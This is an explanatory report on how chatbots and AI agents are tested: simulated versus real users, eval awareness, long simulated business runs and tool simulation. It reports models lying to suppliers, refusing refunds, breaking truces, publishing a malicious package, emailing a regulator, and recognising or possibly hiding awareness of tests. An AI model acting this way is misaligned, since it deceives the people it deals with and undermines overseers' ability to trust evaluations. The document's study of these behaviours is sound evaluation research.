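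Studying old chat logs exposes nobody to new harm, but participants have to share very private conversations and researchers have to read them. One of the 19 people in Moore, Anthis and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The best argument for simulation is that testers can run a conversation like that many times with a simulated user, changing one reply each time.

Simulated users show how the model behaves, but not whether a person would be hurt. *Lost in Delusion* states that it measures replies and not clinical outcomes. Suppose a chatbot apologises to Lee and gently tells him that reality isn't a simulation. Raters will score this as a safe reply, and it probably is. A real Lee might be relieved, or he might conclude that the company had silenced Anima and move to another chatbot. Nobody tested which would happen. When a simulated user does answer, another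 language model generates its reaction, and how closely such models resemble people is an open question. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that real distress rises and falls within short periods, which their orderly stages don't reproduce. Lost sleep, missed work and quarrels with relatives happen outside the chat, so neither the simulation nor the log records them.

Simulations also can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis. The clinical paper *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because no one has yet established that chatbots cause the illness. Moore, Anthis and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. Such notes describe people already in treatment, some of whom would have become ill anyway.

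Companies are better placed than outside researchers to make progress on this question, because they change their models every few months, while some users are in the middle of a spiral. With suitable consent and clinical oversight, a company could track whether those users recover sooner after a switch to a model that challenges delusions than similar users did before the switch.

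## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Researchers can give people and models the same everyday task and the same chatbot, then compare what each writes and how often the chatbot fails. They can't ethically make this comparison for delusional users.

### People and models on the same errand

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people do so, in three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They also ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent in the main comparison was GPT-5.2.

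Simulated customers were more polite and wordier than people, and they gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A person might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated customer often gave a full name, an email address and an order number, so the agent never had to ask for them. Simulated customers were also less likely to complain and more likely to politely suggest another approach. This difference is less certain because the software counted particular words in all messages, not only in those that followed a mistake.

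The agent failed 36.4% of tasks with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose simulators, failing 22.2% of tasks with the easiest. A tester using that simulator would therefore see about six failures for every ten that occurred with people.

The human baseline has weaknesses too. The participants were acting, and a traveller who is really about to lose a fare may be less patient than someone playing one, so the gap could be larger in real use. A program also judged whether each task had succeeded by checking the final state of a database, and the participants considered 70.6% of the runs it marked as failures to be successes. Since the same program scored the runs with people and with simulators, the comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages.

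Four of the 31 simulators were models specially trained to imitate users, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think these four models played the role badly. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which trained user models also substantially lowered the apparent performance of assistants, but there they exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. An impatient customer and a confused one both lower the agent's success rate, so we can't tell from that rate which of them a simulator resembles.

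Stronger models aren't reliably better at simulating users either. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters were not much better at passing for a particular person than a basic model with 8 billion.

### Why a better prompt isn't enough

Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt that told the simulator to be brief and less polite, then tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of the simulator's behavior moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

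Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, compared simulated and real users in conversations with a search assistant. Their default simulated user wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A classifier they trained to tell simulated messages from real ones had an AUROC (0.5 would mean guessing) of 0.88 on the default simulator and about 0.85 on the best prompted version. Showing the simulator examples of real messages brought the average length down to 12.3 words, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.94.

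Changing the model's weights worked much better. The researchers trained a small open model on real users' messages. They then had it write several versions of each message, trained it on the versions that the classifier rated most human, and repeated the process. The classifier's score fell to 0.45, which is no better than guessing.

Three people also read whole dialogues and tried to pick out the real user. They were right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the default simulator, but in only 4 to 11 of 30 with the trained one. Someone guessing would be right about 15 times, so scores as low as 4 suggest that some difference remained and that the readers took it as a sign of a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude instead that people couldn't tell the trained simulator from a real user.

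Using the more realistic, trained simulator changed the test results. On a set of 116 hard questions, real users' searches found something relevant 14% of the time, as did the trained simulator's, compared with 57% for the default simulator's. The search system got a quality score of 0.15 with the default simulator but 0.02 with real users, so a company that required a modest 0.05 would have approved it based on the default simulator. Telling the simulator to write short messages reduced this error but didn't remove it. On an easier set of questions, no simulator showed a detectable error, so the default one was misleading on the questions people struggled with most.

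Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked search systems in the same order whichever simulated user they chose. This fits the evidence that short tests rank models better than they predict failure rates, but it is only partly the same effect, because the ranking came from a separate model that judged the search results. The "real" messages also came from the organisers of a research competition rather than from logs of ordinary use.

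A simulator trained on human conversations may be useful for training agents as well as testing them. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with such a simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The users in the final comparison were also models, so it is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to people.

### What a rater misses in a single dialogue

Researchers often check a simulator by asking people how realistic its conversations look. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a test of how chatbots affect people, chose its simulator by having five experts rate six candidate models for realism from 1 to 10. In *TOOLTURNS*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) checked single messages. A model corrected faulty ones, and people preferred the corrected version in 63.3% of 120 pairs.

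Neither check can detect that a type of user is missing from the simulation. Suppose one in twenty real customers loses their temper, but simulated customers never do. Each simulated conversation would still resemble a real one with a calm customer, so a rater would approve them all. Finding the gap requires comparing the whole set of simulated conversations with a set of real ones.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) makes that comparison by sorting messages into kinds and measuring the overlap between the two collections:

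overlap = 100 × Σ min(p_sim, p_real)

Here p_sim and p_real are the shares of simulated and real users' messages that are of a given kind. Suppose 70% of real messages refine the work, 20% report a bug and 10% add a new task, while the simulator's shares are 90%, 10% and 0%. Adding the smaller share for each kind gives an overlap of 70 + 10 + 0 = 80%, and the remaining 20 points are the total variation distance.

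In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built realsim, a tool for comparing simulated users with real ones. They collected 1,000 real conversations in which someone spent at least four turns on one task, such as planning a trip or asking about their health. A model summarised each task, and seven simulated users attempted the same tasks. They compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features: message length, intentions, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, language, personal details, knowledge and typing errors.

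Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also praised the chatbot far more often than real users did, and expressed joy more often. Their feedback differed from that of real users by 25 to 45 points, compared with only 7 points for UserLM, which was trained on real conversations. UserLM had an advantage because its training conversations came from WildChat, which also supplied part of the test.

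For tests with vulnerable users, the most important result is that personas made all three prompted models less realistic in the personal details they disclosed. Liu and colleagues ran each model twice, once as "a human user" and once with a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. With the persona, GPT-5.2's distance from real users rose from 58 to 92 points. Models given a page of background tend to mention it, while real people mostly leave such details out. Simulated patients who start with a detailed life story may therefore volunteer warning signs that a chatbot would otherwise have to ask about. Rules that make simulated patients withhold some facts until the chatbot asks should reduce this problem.

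Adding more personas doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) found that simulated programmers behaved much alike even when their personas came from a large public collection. The paper measures variety by grouping real users by behaviour and counting how many groups contain at least one simulated user.

### How users react and when they leave

A simulator can push back as often as real users do but at the wrong moments. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with one of the user's beliefs. Several models then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model decided whether each message pushed back.

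| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after disagreement | Pushback after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Each Claude row is based on only about 200 conversations. Real users pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back equally often in both cases because it mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with the user, Luna objected 16% of the time if the judge considered the shared belief correct and 58% of the time if not. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna refuted it.

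This could seriously distort a test of sycophancy, which needs a user who stays wrong. If the simulated user knows the right answer and drops the mistake, the chatbot is never under pressure to accept it. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring their mistaken user to produce a new argument every turn. Their results show how models respond to 25 turns of argument, but not how often a real person would argue for that long.

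Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still objected to agreement as often as to disagreement. The size of the gap is uncertain. Luna often answered a disagreement by restating its request ("I meant ..."). Counting some of those messages as pushback would shrink the gap from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. One of two alternative judges found almost no gap.

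Simulated users also rarely leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that the usual set-up gives a simulated customer a goal it can't abandon. This matters more in longer conversations. If a tenth of real users left after each turn, only about 12% would remain at turn 21, so a test that keeps every user to the end would exaggerate how often people run into late failures. But the people who stay aren't a random sample. The harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied sent or received about 20,600 messages each, so the people most likely to suffer a late failure may also be the least likely to leave.

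### Showing that a failure can happen and estimating how often

Cooperative simulated users make a chatbot look safer than it is, and automated attackers make failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. How much either error matters depends on what the tester wants to know.

Suppose three kinds of people tell a chatbot about a strange belief. Most mention it once and move on, some argue for a few turns, and a few keep coming back with new evidence for fifty turns. The chatbot's risk of endorsing the belief is different for each kind, and each test reaches a different mix of people:

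| Kind of user | Risk of endorsement | Real users | Cooperative simulator | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the belief once | 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 0% |
| Argues for a few turns | 2% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Keeps bringing evidence | 40% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Failure rate measured | | 0.67% | 0.12% | 40% |

The chatbot is the same in all three columns. The cooperative simulator produces a failure rate less than a fifth of the real one, and the attacker produces a rate sixty times the real one.

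One of the attacker's transcripts is enough to show that the chatbot can endorse a delusion, provided that a real person could plausibly have sent the user's messages and the chatbot wrote all its own replies. The simulated user can be more polite or wordy than most real users, because the tester isn't claiming that it is typical. The developer might still object that the chatbot took the conversation for fiction or a test. The tester can check this by rewriting the user's messages in a more natural style and rerunning the conversation.

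A clean result requires simulated users to resemble real ones much more closely, because it is a claim about how often failures happen. The chance that 500 conversations contain no failures is 55% with the cooperative simulator, but about 3% with the real mix of users.

A tester can correct for the mix by measuring the failure rate for each kind of user separately and weighting the results by the real shares, which again gives 0.67% in this example. The estimate depends on an accurate share for the rarest group, persistent users, who account for 60% of the failures. If they made up 2% of the total instead of 1%, the overall rate would be 1.1%. Usually only the company that runs the chatbot can measure that share, but outside testers can still publish the rate for each kind of user and leave the weighting to those with access to the logs.

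Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the auditing tool's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the test scenarios could bring out a behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary".

### What gives a simulated conversation away

Even a test with the right mix of users can go wrong if the target model notices that the user isn't real. To measure how noticeable this is, researchers show a judge model one test transcript and one real one, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript, and 50% means it can't tell the two apart. *Measuring eval awareness*, which used two Anthropic models as judges, describes this measure as fragile.

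*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an attempt to make the simulated user's wording more realistic. The researchers gave Petri's auditor a tool that writes messages modelled on real ones, and tested it on sycophancy scenarios of up to 30 turns. When only the first message was judged, the win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to the ideal 50%, but it didn't improve for whole conversations.

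The judge's reasoning suggests why. It still pointed out that the user's crisis followed a neat story from beginning to end, and that the topic was the sort people test. It also cited users who wrote long, coherent messages while supposedly in distress, though the new tool made this rarer. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful topic but rarely a neat story. The story is therefore the better thing to fix, since testers can't remove the harmful topic without removing the test.

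Anthropic makes the same distinction between cues that come from the task and cues that come from a badly simulated environment, such as tool results that contradict one another. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, reduced the environment cues in tests of coding agents by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the same materials barely helped in a scenario where the agent learns that it is about to be shut down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that models' suspicions depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

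Longer simulated conversations should be easier to recognise as simulated, because every message is another chance for a mistake, but the evidence for this is limited. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports that an auditor with many more turns produced transcripts three to five times as long, and suggests that length could explain why some of them looked less realistic. But the study's best method for making conversations more realistic also made them longer. Most of the real chats in the comparison are also short, so a judge may find a long test odd simply because of its length. A proper experiment would cut the same simulated conversations at several lengths and compare each version with real conversations of that length, but nobody seems to have published one.

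The best method, critique refinement, has the auditor draft four versions of each message. A copy of the target model criticises each draft, the auditor rewrites it, and the copy picks the most realistic version. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. All four models in the main experiment stayed well below 50%, although the small Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 66% to 83% under a variant of the method. Starting from real material works better. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), tests that continued a real coding session had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions. Models also rarely judged OpenAI's replayed ChatGPT traffic to be a test.

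More realistic conversations made Sonnet 4.6 behave worse and GPT-5.5 behave better. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a blunt test made the harm explicit, but often went along when the harm was part of routine work. Many of GPT-5.5's failures were drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that only the blunt scenarios provoked. An unrealistic test can therefore miss failures in one model and cause them in another. Realism can also lower failure rates because models don't notice the temptation, which happened with some models after Anthropic made the temptations in its scenarios subtler.

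The auditor with more turns found worse behaviour than critique refinement did, at similar cost, but its transcripts were less realistic. It is therefore better for showing that a failure is possible, while critique refinement is better for learning how a model ordinarily behaves.

Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI found that during a stage of o3's training that included no safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. After later training, in a scenario about falsifying records, its rate of reasoning about being graded or watched fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had only stopped writing down what it suspected.

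## How can testers reach the late stages of an agent run?

Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package around action 1,400, in a run that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Very few runs get that far with the same opportunity to misbehave. If an agent has a 1% chance at every step of finishing, giving up or breaking down, only about one run in twenty will reach step 300. If the agent misbehaves there one time in ten, a tester needs roughly 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

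Testers also can't run an unreleased agent on a company's live systems and wait. As Williams and colleagues point out, the agent might leak data or break something during the test, which is the harm the test is meant to predict.

### A simulated year in business

Testers can build a simulated world that runs long enough to reach the late stages. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent searched the web for suppliers, ordered by email, and told a second agent to stock the machine. Each action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or five to ten hours of real time, and each model had five runs.

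Every model had runs that failed, usually after the agent made the same mistake about a delivery. A supplier would confirm an order and give an arrival date. On that date the agent assumed the goods had come, although they might not arrive until later in the day, and its attempt to stock the machine failed. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. An o3-mini run that began with the same mistake later stopped using the correct format for tool calls and did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

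Memory limits explain little about when the agents stopped making sales. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full by day 51 on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

Those models are long out of date. The current test is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded. It lasts a full simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of the old breakdowns. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to a summary, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.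 The leading model earns about a quarter of that.

Late failures in these runs now more often involve dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
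| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. On day 303 of another, Grok 4.7 invented a rival's price for cola. These lies came late, but they didn't need a long run before them. Opus 5.5 told the same sort of lie on day 6 of a different run, so a short test with one price negotiation could have caught it.

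An agent must make an agreement before it can break one, so this failure does require a history. Andon Labs also runs a version of its vending test in which several agents compete at one location. In that version, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Simulating a year of business costs about $104 per run with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so Andon Labs ran each new model six times. Catching misconduct that appears in one run in a hundred would take about 300 runs, or roughly $31,000 for Sol and $243,000 for Astra.

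Models can also recognise a famous simulation. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a vending-machine simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model knew it was in a test and remembered the paper. It recalled that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure, which is how Backlund and Petersson's original simulation worked. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. Its suspicion may have reduced its earnings, although Fable 5.1 had also done badly, with $5,422. For a safety test, the greater worry is that an agent may treat customers differently if it believes they are fake.

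In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) made the business larger and more realistic. An agent runs 20 machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days, with demand based on six months of sales records from a real vending company. A simple rule-based program finished with about 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five models. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, finished with 309,000.

Shi and colleagues describe several kinds of late failure, including repeating an error that the agent had already corrected and buying stock that it didn't need. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected itself, then tried the same four impossible deliveries on day 168. In a Kimi K3 run, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. The order included a product that had sold nothing in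 that period, and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate kinds of failure, so the cases don't show how common each kind is.

Assets grew more slowly on days 136 to 165 than on days 16 to 45 in 13 of the 15 runs. The agents may have performed worse as the runs went on, but the weather, holidays and leftover stock had also changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

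Andon Labs has since run a test without a simulation, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and compete for real profit. One business, which sells funeral programs printed the same day, had made two sales and lost $503. The customers are real, but a tester can't run the same market twice, and the agent's mistakes affect real people.

### Restoring a saved run

A tester interested in day 200 can branch from a run saved at that point instead of rerunning the first 199 days. Copying the conversation text isn't enough to do this, because much of the agent's history is stored outside it.

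To restart a run of the AutoVend simulation partway through, for example, a tester has to save the date, the cash, the stock on every shelf and in the warehouse, the orders in transit, the prices and the hidden demand. The agent also keeps a notebook, which survives when the software shortens the conversation, so the tester has to restore that too. The random numbers matter a little as well, because each day's demand depends partly on the random draws of the previous five days, and restarting with fresh numbers would cut short a spell of high or low demand.

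A tester can copy everything in a simulation they wrote themselves, but the environment of a real task is harder to copy. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues restored the code as it stood at the relevant moment, including files that the version-control system wasn't tracking. An agent may also depend on a database, a running program, an inbox or a permission that has since expired. If the history shows that the agent deleted a file but the file is still there, the agent may suspect it is being tested, or it may conclude that its earlier command failed and try something more drastic.

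As with a reloaded chat, the tester can check that a saved state was restored correctly by letting the original model continue from it and comparing what the model does with what it did in the original run. No published study seems to do this over hundreds of further steps.

Even if testers restore a saved state perfectly, the failure rate they measure applies only to runs that reach that point. A state saved from another model's run also has the same weakness as a borrowed chat history.

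### Planting a fault

Testers can also introduce problems early in a run instead of waiting for them to arise. They might make a tool fail at step 50, or put a false figure in a stock record, and watch whether the agent checks, reports the problem, or covers it up. The ambiguous delivery date in the first Vending-Bench worked as a planted fault, although its designers don't present it as one.

To measure a fault's effect, the tester needs matching runs without it. Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers and late deliveries but no otherwise identical version without them, so its scores can't show how much of the agent's lying is a response to being cheated.

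A single matching pair of runs isn't enough, because two runs also differ when the tester changes nothing. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times in the same simulated world with the same random seed. Final assets varied by about 11% of the average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and by 46% for Kimi K3. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fault that cuts final assets by a tenth needs about 20 runs with the fault and 20 without it for the two steadier models, and more than 300 of each for Kimi K3.

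*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make such comparisons carefully. It studies agents that do security tasks in a closed network of simulated services. For each random seed, the agent faces the same generated network three times, with the same settings. In one run, nothing is added. In another, the agent receives a message with useful information after its second completed command. In the third, it receives an irrelevant message with the same number of bytes and lines, because even irrelevant text might change an agent's behaviour. The same design would work for a planted fault, with a harmless change to the record in place of the irrelevant message.

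When the outcome is yes or no, only the pairs that disagree carry information. If b pairs favour one condition and c pairs favour the other, with c the smaller number, the probability of a split at least this uneven by pure chance is

2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 29 pairs against 3, the formula gives about 2.6 in a million.

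Two of their tasks contain planted faults, and both show how such a test can be uninformative. In the first, the agent's preferred access route either works, fails clearly or fails ambiguously, and a longer fallback route is always available. All 30 runs succeeded, so the task couldn't distinguish between the models. The second was meant to compare agents that retry after an ambiguous result with agents that give up. One version rewarded a second try, and in another the result stayed ambiguous. None of the 20 runs reached a second ambiguous result, because the agents generally switched to another route after the first.

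### Letting a model play the tools

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI continued real agent work without touching real systems. They took about 120,000 trajectories from employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, using only runs for which they had the complete state of the code. As in their replay of chat traffic, a newer model took over a recorded history. Here, GPT-5.5 continued work begun by GPT-5.4, and whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, another copy of GPT-5.4 made up the result.

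A model with no further help invents results that don't fit, such as a file listing without a file that the agent has just edited. The researchers gave the tool simulator four kinds of information:

- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 makes the same call that GPT-5.4 made, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. This also reproduces failures such as a service that was briefly down.
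- **The code.** The simulator has a sealed copy of the code from the right moment and can actually run commands that don't need the network.
- **Past tool calls.** A searchable database holds calls and results from other conversations, which show what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up to work out what a network call would have returned, but it can't change anything.

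The researchers tested the result with a judge based on GPT-5.4, which saw the shared history and then the real and simulated continuations in random order. They measured the realism win rate, which is how often the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one. The rate was 11.6% at first and 49.5% with all four kinds of information, close to the ideal 50%. Each kind also helped on its own.

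The judge may have been too easy to fool, because it and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4 and could share blind spots. The researchers did make the test harder by improving the instructions of the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds. A second result doesn't depend on the judge's ability to spot fakes. When GPT-5.4 continued its own runs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real internal data.

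The experiment simulated only the final turn, and the long history before it was real. In coding work, a turn covers everything the agent does after one user message, which can include many tool calls. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can continue a long run realistically for one more turn. Keeping a simulation consistent over several hundred calls would be harder. If a simulator contradicted itself on average once in 500 calls, a run of 200 calls would have a 33% chance of containing a contradiction. The recorded run also becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's.

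Reproducing the recorded tool failures may be important. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator whose tools always work would make an agent look safer than it is.

### Did the run reach the point being tested?

All of these methods can produce a clean result simply because the agent never met the risky situation. Shao and colleagues designed their main task to measure whether an agent can reuse something it learned earlier. The agent has to find a generated value on the simulated network, take 2, 8 or 20 more actions, and then use the value to get in. Ten checkpoints record its progress, and it reaches the third only when the exact value has appeared in something it could read.

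Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15. In nine of its ten failed runs, Flash never saw the value it had to remember, so those failures don't show poor memory. It succeeded in five of the six runs where it did see the value.

The researchers suspected that Flash was wasting effort on a remote-login service instead of looking at web services. Their useful message told it only which services were which. In 87 matched pairs, Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs with this message and 65.5% with the irrelevant one. Once it had found the value, it completed the task 97.6% of the time.

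They then repeated the experiment, unchanged, on Gemini 3.7 Flash. This model found the value in 98.9% of runs with the irrelevant message but only 79.1% with the useful one. It completed the task in 36.1% of the runs in which it had found the value. The researchers didn't establish why. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, which they kept from the earlier experiment and which might not suit a newer model.

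These experiments measure skill, but an early breakdown distorts a safety test in the same way. The measured rate of misconduct is

P(misconduct) = P(reaches the situation) × P(misconduct | reaches it)

Suppose one agent reaches an unguarded payment system in 10% of its runs and misuses it in half of those. Another reaches it in 90% of its runs and misuses it in a tenth of those. The first agent misuses the system in 5% of all its runs and the second in 9%, so the more dangerous agent looks safer. If a later version of the first agent reaches the system as often as the second, and is still as likely to misuse it once there, it will do so in 45% of all runs. A developer might blame the new training for a fault the earlier version already had.

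Testers can avoid this by reporting how many runs reached the situation and calculating the failure rate from those runs alone. If Flash's 15 runs had been a safety test and none had shown misconduct, counting all 15 would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 18% on the misconduct rate. Counting only the six that reached the tested state would give about 39%. Those six may also be unusual, since an agent that gets further may be more careful or more persistent than one that doesn't.

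A hint that steers the agent to the right place can raise the number for one model but may not help another, as the result for Gemini 3.7 Flash shows.
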